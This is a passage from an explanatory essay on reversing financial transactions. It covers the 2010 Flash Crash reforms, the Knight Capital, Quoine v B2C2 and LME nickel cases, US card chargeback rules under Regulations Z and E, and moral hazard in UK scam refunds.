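Some firms told investigators that it played a part. FOW quotes the final staff report, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), on what happened after certain firms' automated systems had shut themselves down. The traders had to decide what to do next, and among the things they weighed was the potential for trades to be broken, "leaving their firms inadvertently long or short". (A firm is long when it owns shares and short when it owes them.)

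The same traders also wondered whether the prices on their screens were real, how close they were to their risk limits, how much they had already lost that day and whether their computers could cope with the volume. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. The traders recalled these worries to a regulator afterwards, and nobody measured how much buying each one prevented. The systems had shut down because prices were moving violently, so the prospect of cancellation can explain why a firm was slow to return but not why it stopped trading.

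The worry was still reasonable, especially for firms that earn a small margin on each trade. Such a firm could have bought the $40 share at $20 and resold it at $22, making $2 if both trades stood. If officials later set the cancellation line between those prices, the purchase would be cancelled but the sale would stand, so the firm would have to replace the share at $39 and would lose $17. A chance of just over one in ten that this would happen was enough to eliminate the expected profit. The line was eventually set at $16, so both trades would have stood, but the firm couldn't have known that at 2:47.

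WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain*, a trade-press commentary, complained that firms which help to stop a market's fall by buying face a good chance of having those trades broken. Cancelling a purchase at a penny is not much of a loss to the market, since a one-cent bid supports nobody. It is more serious that the exchanges would also have cancelled a purchase by somebody who bid $15 when the next bid was a penny, although $15 was by far the best price on offer. The final report accepted the general point. In a passage reproduced in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), the staff observed that uncertainty about when trades will be broken can affect traders' strategies and their willingness to provide liquidity, that is, to buy or sell when others want to trade.

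### The reforms

Schapiro met the heads of six markets and FINRA on May 10, and they agreed that the rules on erroneous trades and trading pauses had to be clear and the same in every market. Four changes followed, three of which were meant to prevent bad trades so that no one would have to cancel them.

The SEC and the exchanges banned stub quotes. Market makers now have to keep their quotes within a set distance of the going price, so a penny bid no longer meets their obligation to quote. The SEC had already adopted a separate short-selling rule in February 2010, but trading venues had until November to comply. That rule restricts short sales at or below the best bid once a share has dropped 10 percent in a day, so it would have covered many of the penny sales.

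Brokers also had to add pre-trade risk controls, which automatically reject an order before it reaches an exchange if its price or size is out of line or it exceeds the customer's credit. These controls are well suited to catching mistyped orders and out-of-control programs. They would probably have helped less on May 6, because the staff found no evidence of a typing error, and an ordinary market order to sell a few hundred shares would have passed every check.

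The exchanges introduced pauses for single stocks as a trial. If a share moved 10 percent within five minutes, all US markets stopped trading it for five minutes. The futures market had already used a pause on the day of the crash, when an automatic mechanism halted the E-mini for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. The price began to recover when trading resumed. The mechanism was tied to a published "no bust" range of six points either way, roughly half a percent.

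On June 10, the SEC approved a trial of trading pauses for stocks in the S&P 500. The trial left out ETFs, which had made up most of the securities with broken trades. In September, the SEC extended it to certain ETFs and to the Russell 1000, a broader list of large companies. A pause starts after the price has moved, so it can't prevent the trade that triggers it. The later price bands address that problem.

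The fourth change set fixed thresholds for breaking trades. The broker Instinet (2011) described an early case involving a family of funds that the trial pauses did not cover. The reference price was the opening price of $25.32, so the 10 percent threshold for events in a handful of securities was a little under $23.

Firms can still lose money on linked trades under fixed thresholds. If a firm buys a share at a price just beyond the threshold and resells it just inside, the purchase will be cancelled but the firm will still have to honor the sale. It can now see this risk in advance, though, and can keep the share until the exchange has ruled on the purchase.

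## What happened when cancellation was refused, or challenged in court?

In three well-documented cases, the outcome depended more on the rules in force before the trade than on how obvious the error was. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 on trades it had not meant to make, because most of them did not meet the exchanges' threshold for breaking trades. A cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore cancelled 13 trades made at about 250 times the market price and lost in court, because its own terms made trades irreversible. The London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled $12 billion of nickel trades that both sides had meant to make, and won in court because its rules allowed it to cancel them.

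### Knight Capital's unwanted shares

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight began installing new software for that system on eight servers. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one of them. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

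The old code sent small orders until they added up to the customer's full order. In 2005, Knight moved the part that counted the shares already traded and never retested the code. The new software reused a setting that had once turned on the old code. When the market opened on August 1, orders with that setting reached the eighth server, and the old code began sending small orders with no working check for when to stop.

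Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Senior staff could see a large position growing but could not quickly tell where it came from. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the old code to start up on those as well. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent employees 97 automatic emails with an error message that named the old code, but nobody had acted on them.

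By the end Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The exchanges' thresholds for breaking trades measured only price. With this many stocks involved, a trade had to be at least 30 percent from its reference price, however clear Knight's mistake was. The SEC counted 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight made up over half the trading. The exchanges broke trades in only a few stocks, and Knight was left with its positions in the rest.

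Knight's error was mainly in how many shares it traded, rather than in the prices. Its loss came to about 7 percent of the combined size of the positions. On a $40 share that is $2.80, well short of the $12 gap required for cancellation.

Letting the trades stand left the loss with the firm that could most easily have prevented it. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have caught the missed server. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but had not connected it to anything that would stop the trading. On top of the trading loss, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule requiring pre-trade controls.

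The traders on the other side of Knight's orders had done nothing wrong. Some got better prices than they would have otherwise, and some got worse ones. Many had presumably traded again since, so breaking all 4 million trades would have passed part of Knight's loss to them.

### A platform bound by its own terms

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore where customers could trade ether for bitcoin. It was also the exchange's main market maker, and its chief technical officer estimated that it accounted for about 98 percent of market-making trades. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal traced the disputed trades to a password change on April 13, 2017. Quoine failed to update its market-making program to match, so the program could no longer get prices from other exchanges. Without those prices, it stopped placing new orders, and its existing orders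 dwindled over the next six days.

Two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and a Mr. Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The platform continually estimated what it would cost them to buy the ether back, based on the orders still available. When hardly any orders were left, it calculated that they might be unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

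The best price came from B2C2, another market maker. Its program needed a starting price at all times, so Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether for times when the platform had too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate, that ether was worth about 12 bitcoin.

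The platform settled the trades immediately, which pushed both customers' bitcoin balances below zero. Quoine discovered this the next day. With Pulsar's "strenuous encouragement", it cancelled the trades and reversed the entries, and B2C2 sued.

A US officer applying a percentage guideline could easily have broken trades like these, but Quoine had no such rule. Its terms of use made filled orders "irreversible", and the court held that this bound Quoine as well as its customers.

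Quoine relied on a warning elsewhere on its website that it might cancel a trade made at an "aberrant value". It had posted the warning four weeks before the trades, in a statement about the risks of virtual currencies. The court held that the warning had not changed the contract, because Quoine had given users no indication that the page contained a new term. The warning would not have helped Quoine anyway, because it dealt with faults that produced a price the customer had not intended, and B2C2's program had quoted exactly the price that Boonen gave it.

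The judges also refused to imply an unwritten power to reverse abnormal trades, because it would have contradicted the word "irreversible". Four of the five judges upheld Quoine's liability for reversing the trades unilaterally, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

The trial judge did not order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin. Bitcoin's price had risen so much by the time of the trial that he thought handing it over would cause Quoine substantial hardship, so he left B2C2 to claim damages later.

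### Whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract?

Quoine also argued that the trades were based on a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Two people trading face to face would probably notice a price 250 times the market price. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until they had happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

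The court chose to examine the programmer's state of mind. Both sides had traded through deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input, so B2C2's offer followed from decisions that Boonen had made when he wrote the code. The court asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had set out to take advantage of such a mistake.

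The court took into account anything that the programmer, or a person running the program, had learned by the time the contract was made. Otherwise, someone could discover a fault in the market, leave an innocently written program running to profit from it, and still claim ignorance.

Boonen had cut the fallback price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge accepted that Boonen had chosen it mainly to keep the program working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought it unlikely that anybody would trade at that price, and he did not know about Quoine's fault. On the morning after the trades he sent Quoine an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The appeal judges thought a man who had planned to exploit such a breakdown would not have reacted this way.

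The appeal judges also found that the two customers' mistake did not justify cancelling the trade, because it concerned the circumstances of the trade and not its terms. The customers had assumed that the platform would work properly. The programs on both sides had worked as designed and had produced the price.

Two academics, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had criticized the trial judge's approach as unrealistic because a programmer can't know about a mistake that somebody else will make later. The Court of Appeal answered that the programmer need only have contemplated the type of mistake, not its details. This test works reasonably well for a program with a fixed price, but it would be much harder to apply to an AI agent whose developer neither chose nor could predict the price it offered. The knowledge of the person running the agent might then matter more, but the court did not have to decide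 such a case.

### A morning of nickel trades

The London Metal Exchange (LME) is the world's main market for industrial metals, and its most heavily traded nickel contract is for delivery in three months. On Friday, March 4, 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, the contract closed at $28,919 a metric ton. On Monday it rose to about $50,000. At 6:08 a.m. on Tuesday, March 8, it reached $101,365. The LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15 and announced at 12:05 that it was cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight. According to the High Court's *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (2023), the cancelled trades were worth about $12 billion.

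The *Final Notice* (2025) from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, attributed most of the volatility to very large positions that traders held outside the exchange, where the LME could not see them. Mistyped orders and runaway programs were not the main cause. Some senior LME staff suspected at the time that traders who had sold nickel short were buying it back to limit their losses, which would have driven the price up further.

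Firms on the losing side were in danger of running out of money. LME Clear, the exchange's sister company, stands between every buyer and seller and guarantees every contract. To protect itself, it collects a deposit, called margin, and demands more when prices move against a firm. On Monday three firms had failed to pay the morning's margin call on time, and two said they were out of cash. According to the FCA, margin calls based on Tuesday's price of about $80,000 would have totalled some $20 billion and probably caused several firms to default.

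The LME chose which trades to cancel by when they were made, whereas US exchanges had chosen by price after the Flash Crash. It cancelled all of Tuesday's nickel trades, including any made soon after the market opened at just under $50,000, and left Monday's alone. If two firms sold at that price, one late on Monday and the other a few hours later, only the second lost its contract. Jane Street, a trading firm, made the first of its cancelled trades at 1:37 a.m., but the LME's chief executive did not conclude that the market had become disorderly until about 5:50.

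### The challenge in court

The sellers lost the most from the cancellation, because they had agreed to sell at prices that soon looked very high. The Elliott hedge funds claimed $456 million in lost profits and Jane Street about $15 million. An exchange like the LME is immune from most claims for damages over its regulatory work, but not from claims under human rights law, as Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) explains. Elliott and Jane Street therefore argued that the LME had unlawfully interfered with their possessions. They also argued that it had acted irrationally. On appeal, Elliott added that the LME had no power to cancel the trades, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Court of Appeal dismisses challenge against London Metal Exchange nickel ruling*.

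Their wider complaint was that traders should be able to rely on trades made in good faith, as Jane Street said in a statement reported by Tobin and Desai (2023) in *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*. A former head of market operations at the LME also gave evidence for the two firms on how LME Clear should have calculated its margin calls. LME Clear had a rule that let it amend prices it thought did not reflect the market. It could perhaps have used this rule to reduce the margin calls and let the trades stand, but it would then have had less protection if the high prices had turned out to be real.

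The LME relied on a rule that allowed it to "cancel, vary or correct" any trade where it considered this appropriate. Everyone who trades on the LME, even through a broker, must accept its rules, so Elliott and Jane Street had agreed to this one. UK law also requires exchanges to be able to cancel trades in exceptional cases.

The High Court rejected the claims in November 2023. It held that the LME could cancel trades in exceptional circumstances and did not have to consult traders first, as reported in *LME triumphs in lawsuit over cancelled nickel trades* (2023). Elliott lost its appeal in October 2024. One appeal judge called the price movement "a once in a generation event", according to Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*.

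Elliott won one point on appeal. The Court of Appeal decided that Elliott had owned something the LME could take away, even though the LME had not finished processing its agreed sales into full contracts. But Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains that Elliott's rights had been subject to the LME's power to cancel from the start, so the cancellation did not infringe them. Quoine's terms, by contrast, gave B2C2 a trade that nobody could undo.

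The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025, and three other groups of claimants then dropped their cases, according to the London Metal Exchange's *Judicial review*.

The courts ruled that the LME was allowed to cancel the trades, not that cancelling them was the best choice. The High Court judges observed that much of the expert evidence against the LME was criticism of the merits of its decisions and did little to show whether they were lawful.

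### The price bands that staff had switched off

The LME had automatic price bands that should have slowed the rise, and a small team in Hong Kong operated them overnight. According to the FCA, the LME had trained this team to treat the bands as protection against errors and to make sure genuine trades could go through. When genuine orders kept hitting the upper limit on Tuesday morning, the team widened the bands several times. At about 4:49 a.m., with nickel at $60,000, the team switched them off. The price climbed another $41,000 in the next 80 minutes.

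The team did not alert senior managers, and nobody had instructed it to. The managers found out on about March 9, the day after they cancelled the trades. When they judged the market disorderly, they did not know that their own staff had removed its only automatic limit on price swings. The LME then took more than two months to tell the FCA, although the regulator did not suggest that the LME had meant to mislead anyone.

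In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, reduced from £13.2 million because the exchange settled early. It was the FCA's first enforcement action against a recognised investment exchange, according to Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a Recognised Investment Exchange*. The fine was for poor controls in the period up to 8:15 a.m. on March 8, 2022, when nickel trading stopped, so it did not cover the decision to cancel trades.

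The LME accepted that weaknesses in its systems had made the price rise faster. It also pointed out that the FCA had not found that price bands could have prevented the underlying disorder, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025).

After the crisis, the LME limited daily price moves to 15 percent from the previous closing price. Had that limit been in place, nickel could not have traded above about $33,300 on Monday or $38,200 on Tuesday. Some traders who needed to buy might have had to wait for days. But the margin calls would have been far smaller, and the managers would have had time to find out what was happening before they had $12 billion of trades to consider cancelling.

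### When the decider has money at stake

Quoine and the LME both had something to gain from cancelling trades. The US exchanges in the Knight case had less to gain and less freedom to cancel.

| | Knight Capital | Quoine | LME nickel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | US exchanges | Quoine | the LME |
| Power to cancel | only beyond a set price gap | none | broad, under its own rules |
| Decider's interest | keeping a large customer | its own fault and its own loans | its sister company's guarantee |
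| Who bore the loss | Knight | Quoine, which owes damages | sellers in the cancelled trades |

Quoine had the clearest interest in cancelling the trades. Its own fault had set them off, and it had lent ether to the two customers, whose accounts were now below zero. The customers might also have had a claim against Quoine for their losses. Cancelling the trades would remove all of these problems at B2C2's expense. The court ruled against Quoine because of the contract, so a platform with the same interest and better-drafted terms might well have won.

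The LME and LME Clear are both profit-making companies with the same ultimate owner, Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing, and some people sat on both boards. The cancellation protected LME Clear, which would have had to deal with any defaults. But defaults could also have harmed other firms and the wider metals trade, and the LME had a legal duty to keep its market orderly. An independent official might have made the same decision, but the firms that lost by it never had one decide their case. They could only go to court, which considered whether the LME had acted lawfully, and the litigation lasted until almost three years after the trades.

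In the Knight case, NSCC, not the exchanges, guaranteed the trades. The exchanges might have wanted to help Knight because it brought them so much business, but the fixed threshold for cancelling trades left them little room to do so. It also gave them a way to explain their decision to Knight.

An exchange can also have reasons not to cancel trades, or reasons both for and against. In January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold opening auctions in many stocks, so trading began without the auction that normally sets the first price. The exchange voided some of the trades, and firms could seek payment for other losses through a claims process. Under such an arrangement, voiding another trade may save the exchange from paying a claim, but the trader on the other side loses a gain. The exchange therefore has a reason to void more trades, unless fixed rules limit what it can void.

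A fixed rule would also have changed the result in the nickel market. A 30 percent threshold, measured from Monday's close of about $50,000, would have cancelled purchases at $65,000 or more and let cheaper ones stand. Jane Street would have kept its earliest trades, and the LME would have had no discretion over them. But LME Clear might still have had to demand margin based on a price close to $65,000 from firms that had already struggled to pay on Monday.

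## How does a card chargeback return money to a buyer?

In a chargeback, the buyer's bank credits the buyer and recovers the sum from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. US law governs the credit, and the card network's rules govern the recovery. The buyer's bank may therefore owe its customer a refund that it can't recover from anyone.

An exchange official reviewing a trade looks mainly at its price, while a bank handling a card dispute checks whether the buyer made the purchase, received what was ordered and paid the agreed amount. This can take months because the buyer and the merchant hold most of the evidence and each sends it through a bank.

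### A $200 dispute, step by step

A complaint about a card purchase travels from the buyer to the issuer (the buyer's bank), through the card network to the acquirer (the merchant's bank), and on to the merchant.

Suppose Joan pays an online shop $200 by credit card for what she believes is a winter coat, and a raincoat arrives. She can complain to her card issuer under CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, the part of Regulation Z, a federal rule, that covers credit card billing errors. She has to complain in writing, and the issuer has to receive her notice within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the charge. She doesn't have to contact the shop first. Until the issuer decides, she need not pay the $200 or any interest on it, and the issuer may not try to collect the money or report her as late, though it may still count the $200 against her credit limit.

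The issuer next assigns Joan's complaint a reason code, the number a card network gives to each permitted ground for a dispute. *Visa chargeback rules*, a guide by the payment company Solidgate, lists four groups of Visa codes: fraud (codes starting with 10), authorization (11), processing errors (12) and consumer disputes (13). Joan's complaint belongs in the last group. The code determines which claim the shop has to answer. If the issuer had filed the case as fraud, proof that the shop sent the right item would not show that Joan ordered it.

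At this point the issuer may give Joan a provisional credit of $200, which it can take back if it rejects her claim. Regulation Z allows this but doesn't require it, since a credit-card customer can withhold payment. A debit-card customer has already lost the money, so the rules for debit cards require a provisional credit if the investigation takes a long time.

The issuer then sends the chargeback. The network moves $200 from the acquirer to the issuer in a later settlement. The acquirer debits the shop, which no longer has the raincoat, and usually adds a fee.

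The shop can accept the loss or send evidence. Here it has an order record and a confirmation email, which show that Joan clicked on the raincoat. The acquirer forwards them and presents the charge again, and the $200 usually moves back to the acquirer and the shop.

Written records matter most when a merchant replies to a chargeback. Elavon's *MasterCard Reason Codes*, an acquirer's guide for merchants, warns that for disputed chip-card payments, verbal agreements don't count and security-camera images are not valid documentation. Elavon also tells merchants not to start a refund once a chargeback has begun, presumably because they might pay the buyer twice.

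If the issuer still believes its customer, it can ask the acquirer to reconsider, a step called pre-arbitration. If the acquirer refuses, the issuer can take the case to arbitration, where the network decides which bank bears the loss. Arbitration carries fees, so neither bank has much reason to take a $200 dispute that far. Joan and the shop take no direct part and depend on how well their banks argue.

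Joan's issuer drops the dispute after seeing the order record. It has to explain its decision to her in writing and, if she asks, send her copies of the evidence. She then has at least 10 days to pay before the issuer may report her as late.

The table shows who has the money and the raincoat after each step. It leaves out the acquirer, which only passes the money on here.

| After this step | Joan | Issuer | Shop |
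|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase settles | raincoat, owes $200 | has paid $200 | $200 |
| Claim | raincoat, may withhold $200 | has paid $200 | $200 |
| Provisional credit | raincoat, owes nothing for now | has paid $200 | $200 |
| Chargeback | raincoat, owes nothing for now | has its $200 back | neither |
| Shop's evidence | raincoat, owes nothing for now | has paid $200 again | $200 |
| Issuer rejects the claim | raincoat, owes $200 | Joan owes it $200 | $200 |

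If Joan had won, she would have kept the credit and still had the raincoat, although under network rules a buyer who received the wrong goods should generally offer to return them.

### Two clocks

The network's timetable can run longer than the legal one. For Mastercard disputes, Elavon lists 45 days for its reply to the chargeback, 45 days for the issuer to open pre-arbitration, 30 days for Elavon to respond and 10 days for the issuer to escalate. If each side uses all its time, 130 days pass before arbitration begins.

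Regulation Z gives the issuer much less time. It has to acknowledge Joan's notice within 30 days and settle her claim within two full billing cycles, or 90 days at most. After that, it can't take back a credit it has given her for the error, even if new evidence shows no error occurred. If the issuer credits Joan, fights the shop for months and then loses, it has to bear the $200 itself. It can still take back a duplicate credit if the shop has also refunded her. An issuer that misses the deadline, or doesn't explain why it rejected the claim, generally has to credit the customer as well.

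Merchants have much less time to respond to a dispute than cardholders have to file one. According to Chargeflow, a company that handles disputes for merchants, cardholders usually have 120 days to file a Visa dispute, and up to 540 days in specified cases. The acquirer Adyen gives merchants 9 days to respond if it processed the payment locally in the United States or Canada, and 18 days elsewhere. A small shop can therefore have little more than a week to find its records for a months-old order.

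### What US law promises the buyer

Regulation Z covers credit cards, while Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including those through ACH, the network US banks use for wages, bills and other routine transfers. CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* sets the deadlines for debit cards and transfers.

| | Regulation Z | Regulation E |
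|---|---|---|
| Buyer's deadline | 60 days after the first statement with the charge | 60 days after the first statement with the error |
| Form of notice | written | spoken or written |
| Bank's deadline | two billing cycles, at most 90 days | 10 business days, or 45 days with provisional credit |
| Money in the meantime | buyer may withhold payment | bank must credit the account after 10 business days |
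| Buyer's greatest loss from unauthorized use | $50 | $50, $500 or more, depending on how fast the buyer reports it |
| Goods that never arrive | covered | not on the list of errors |

The 45-day limit extends to 90 days for a debit-card purchase from a merchant, a transfer that began outside the United States, or an account less than 30 days old. The customer can use the full provisional credit in the meantime. If the bank decides there was no error, it can take the money back, but it must notify the customer and honor checks and preauthorized payments for five business days without an overdraft charge.

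The two regulations set quite different limits on a customer's loss. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a credit card customer owes at most $50 for unauthorized use. If a thief used only the card number, as in most online fraud, the customer owes nothing.

With a debit card, how much a customer can lose depends on how quickly they report the theft. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets three levels of liability. Suppose Joan discovers on Monday that somebody has stolen her debit card. The thief takes $100 that day and $600 on Friday. If she tells her bank by Wednesday, within two business days, she loses at most $50, and the bank can block the card before Friday. If she waits until the next Monday, she could be responsible for $50 of the first theft and all $600 of the second, but the rule caps her total at $500, so the bank bears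 the other $200 of the $700 stolen. The bank can charge her for Friday's theft only if it can show that an earlier report would have prevented it.

If she ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days, the $500 cap no longer applies to what a thief takes after the 60 days and before she reports it. She can lose all of that money, provided the bank can show that she could have prevented the loss by reporting in time. Carelessness alone, such as writing the PIN on the card, doesn't raise these limits, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*.

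These rules protect companies less than consumers. Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The $50 limit also covers business credit cards, but a company and its card issuer can agree to drop it if the issuer provides cards for ten or more employees. A company whose software buys supplies on a corporate card may therefore have to rely on its contract and the card network's rules.

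### When the bank and the network disagree

The customer's legal right is a claim against their own bank, while a chargeback is that bank's claim against the merchant's bank. Network rules can add to the customer's legal rights but can't reduce them. The CFPB gives the example of network rules that count the 60 days for reporting an error from the transaction, although the law counts them from the statement. Suppose Joan makes a debit-card payment on March 1 and her bank sends the statement on March 31. The network's deadline would be April 30, but she has a legal right to report an error until May 30. Her bank would break the law if it rejected her report on May 10 because the network's deadline had passed.

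Some network rules also let a bank require a customer to contact the merchant before the bank investigates. Regulation E doesn't allow this for the errors it covers, and the bank must start investigating promptly once the customer reports one. The law makes any waiver of this duty in the customer's contract ineffective.

Network rules also cover some cases that the law doesn't. If Joan had paid the shop by debit card and no coat had arrived, Regulation E would not have helped her, because it doesn't count non-delivery as an error. She could still have asked her bank for a chargeback, since Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide Merchant Edition* (2023) includes one for goods or services not provided. But a right under network rules belongs to the bank, and she couldn't make the bank use it, though she could insist on an investigation that the law requires.

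### Which complaints count

In most disputes, the buyer claims that they didn't authorize the payment, that the goods didn't arrive or were not as described, or that somebody made a processing error.

"Authorize" has two meanings here. When a card payment goes through, the issuer authorizes it by sending an automatic approval. But the law asks whether the cardholder, or somebody with authority from the cardholder, made the purchase. A thief's purchase can have the bank's approval and still be unauthorized in law. Visa files such cases under fraud, and keeps its separate "authorization" group for problems with the bank's approval. (Whether a buyer has authorized what a piece of software buys is a harder question, and state law largely decides who has authority.)

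Some fraud claims are honest mistakes. Visa's *Other Fraud*, a guide to disputes over purchases made without the physical card, lists unclear merchant names among the common causes. A customer who bought a coat from a shop may not recognize the parent company's name on the statement.

The second ground covers goods that never arrive, arrive late, arrive in the wrong quantity or go to the wrong address. Under Regulation Z, poor quality in goods the buyer has accepted is not a billing error. If Joan accepts the right coat and its seams split a week later, she therefore has no billing error to dispute. However, Mastercard's guide lists a chargeback for goods that are "not as described or defective", so her issuer may still be able to recover the money.

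Regulation Z also has a separate rule that can help with a defective coat. It lets a cardholder raise most of the claims against the card issuer that she could raise against the shop. She must first have tried in good faith to settle the dispute with the shop. The purchase must normally have cost more than $50 and taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. Where an online purchase took place depends on state law, so a buyer can't always tell in advance whether she meets the location condition. The rule covers only what she still owes. If she has already paid off $150 of the coat, she can withhold only the remaining $50.

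Processing errors are usually the easiest to prove. If the shop charges $2,000 for the $200 coat, the receipt shows the mistake. Joan keeps the coat and gets $1,800 back. Charging twice for one order is also a processing error.

A chargeback does not cover the buyer's own mistakes. If Joan types 10 instead of 1 and the shop sends ten coats at the listed price, the shop has processed her order correctly, so none of the three grounds applies. Similarly, the percentage test for share trades does not consider mistaken quantities. A buyer's software could make the same mistake with the same result.

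A buyer can't charge back a purchase just because she regrets it. The merchant has delivered what it promised and may have paid for shipping, and a returned item may be worth less than a new one. If buyers could charge back any purchase they regretted, a shop could not count on keeping its money until the filing window closed, perhaps four months later. A buyer who changes her mind has to use the shop's return policy, which Visa expects merchants to publish clearly. She has grounds for a chargeback only if the shop owes her a refund under that policy and doesn't pay it.

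### How earlier purchases can defeat a fraud claim

Merchants used to find it hard to contest a claim that somebody else had made an online purchase, because a delivery receipt shows that a parcel reached an address but not who ordered it. Card networks now let merchants use the customer's own history to help show who placed the order.

Suppose Joan bought shoes from the shop in January and a hat in February and disputed neither. In August she claims that a stranger used her card to buy a $200 jacket. The shop's records show that all three orders came from the same phone and customer account and went to her home. A thief who had only her card number would be unlikely to use her phone or send the jacket to her house. The earlier orders therefore suggest that she, or somebody close to her, bought the jacket.

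Visa's version of this rule is called Compelling Evidence 3.0. If the earlier purchases meet its conditions, the fraud dispute fails and the issuer can't pass the loss to the merchant. Visa promoted the change in 2023 as a way for merchants to fight first-party misuse, in which cardholders dispute purchases they made themselves. The payment company RapidCents reports that Visa's April 2026 rules include further updates to Compelling Evidence 3.0, due to apply from October 2026.

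A match is good evidence, but it links the order to a device or an account and can't prove who was using it. A housemate who ordered on Joan's unlocked phone would produce the same records, and so would an intruder who took over her shop account and didn't change the delivery address. An order placed by a program through her account would probably match too, whatever she had told the program to buy.

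A bank may use a customer's purchase history as evidence when it investigates a dispute, but it must also consider other relevant information. The official comments on Regulation Z list steps an issuer may take in a reasonable investigation, including comparing the disputed purchase with the customer's usual pattern and checking where the goods were sent. Under Regulation E, the CFPB found that one institution had failed to investigate reasonably because it summarily denied claims whenever the customer had bought from the same merchant before, without considering other relevant information such as the customer's own account of what happened.

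An issuer can therefore lose the dispute with the merchant because of the earlier purchases and still owe Joan a refund. For example, she may have a police report showing that somebody had stolen her phone the day before the jacket order. The issuer would have to consider that report even if the network had already decided the dispute in the merchant's favor.

### Cards compared with other ways to pay

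With other payment methods, a customer's chance of getting money back depends on whether anybody can take it from the recipient without the recipient's consent and, if nobody can, whether the customer's bank has to cover the loss. Cards do well on both, partly because the acquirer pays if the shop can't.

The ratings below are a rough judgment for a US consumer who reports the problem promptly. They are based on the rules, not on measured recovery rates.

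| Payment method | Someone else made the payment | Buyer paid, but the goods never came |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | high | high |
| Debit card | high | fairly high, through a chargeback |
| ACH transfer | high | low |
| Wire | low to moderate | low |
| Instant payment | fairly high, from the buyer's bank | low |
| Stablecoin | very low | very low |

ACH protects people well against unauthorized payments because Regulation E applies and a bank can generally return an unauthorized debit to the bank that sent it. But ACH has no procedure like a card dispute for someone who approved a payment and never received the goods.

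A wire is a single transfer from one bank to another, often for a large sum such as the price of a house. Once the recipient's bank has accepted it, the sender's bank can ask for the money back but normally can't take it. Regulation E doesn't cover most wires. Other laws can require a bank to refund an unauthorized wire, but a bank that followed an agreed security procedure has a strong defense.

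Instant payments arrive within seconds and are then final, but a consumer can still have a claim against their own bank. If a thief gets into Joan's account and sends himself an instant payment, the CFPB treats that as an unauthorized transfer, and the bank has to apply the usual limits on her loss. Of the three remedies for a $100 error, this is compensation, because the thief may still have the money. If Joan herself sends the payment to a shop that turns out to be fake, she has authorized the transfer, and Regulation E gives her no refund.

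Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Owners can send them directly to each other over a shared digital ledger, without an issuer or acquirer in the middle. The company behind a stablecoin can sometimes freeze stolen tokens, but freezing them does not return them to the owner. A buyer who has paid a dishonest shop in stablecoins usually has to persuade the shop to give a refund, or sue it.

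## Does the right to reverse make people careless or invite abuse?

People with a right to reverse may take less care because someone else will bear the loss, which economists call moral hazard, or they may use the right dishonestly. The best test of carelessness comes from the UK, where banks have had to refund many victims of bank-transfer scams since October 2024. Scam losses fell in the first year, probably in part because banks took more care, and there is no good evidence that customers became less careful. Abuse is harder to measure because a false claim that succeeds looks like a true one. It is easiest to see in a prediction market where traders could cancel a bet after they knew the result.

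### Who can prevent the loss?

Suppose Joan is about to send £1,000 to a seller she has never dealt with. If one such seller in a hundred is a fraudster, her average loss is £10. Ten minutes of checking would reveal any fraud, and she will probably check if those ten minutes are worth less than £10 to her. If her bank has promised to refund her, checking saves her only the trouble of claiming a refund, so she may not bother.

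The usual reply is that the £10 now falls on the bank, which may be able to see that the seller's account opened last week and has since received money from thirty strangers. If the bank can stop nearly all such payments for £1 each, promising a refund lowers the total cost even if Joan stops checking, but it raises the total if only Joan could have spotted the fraud.

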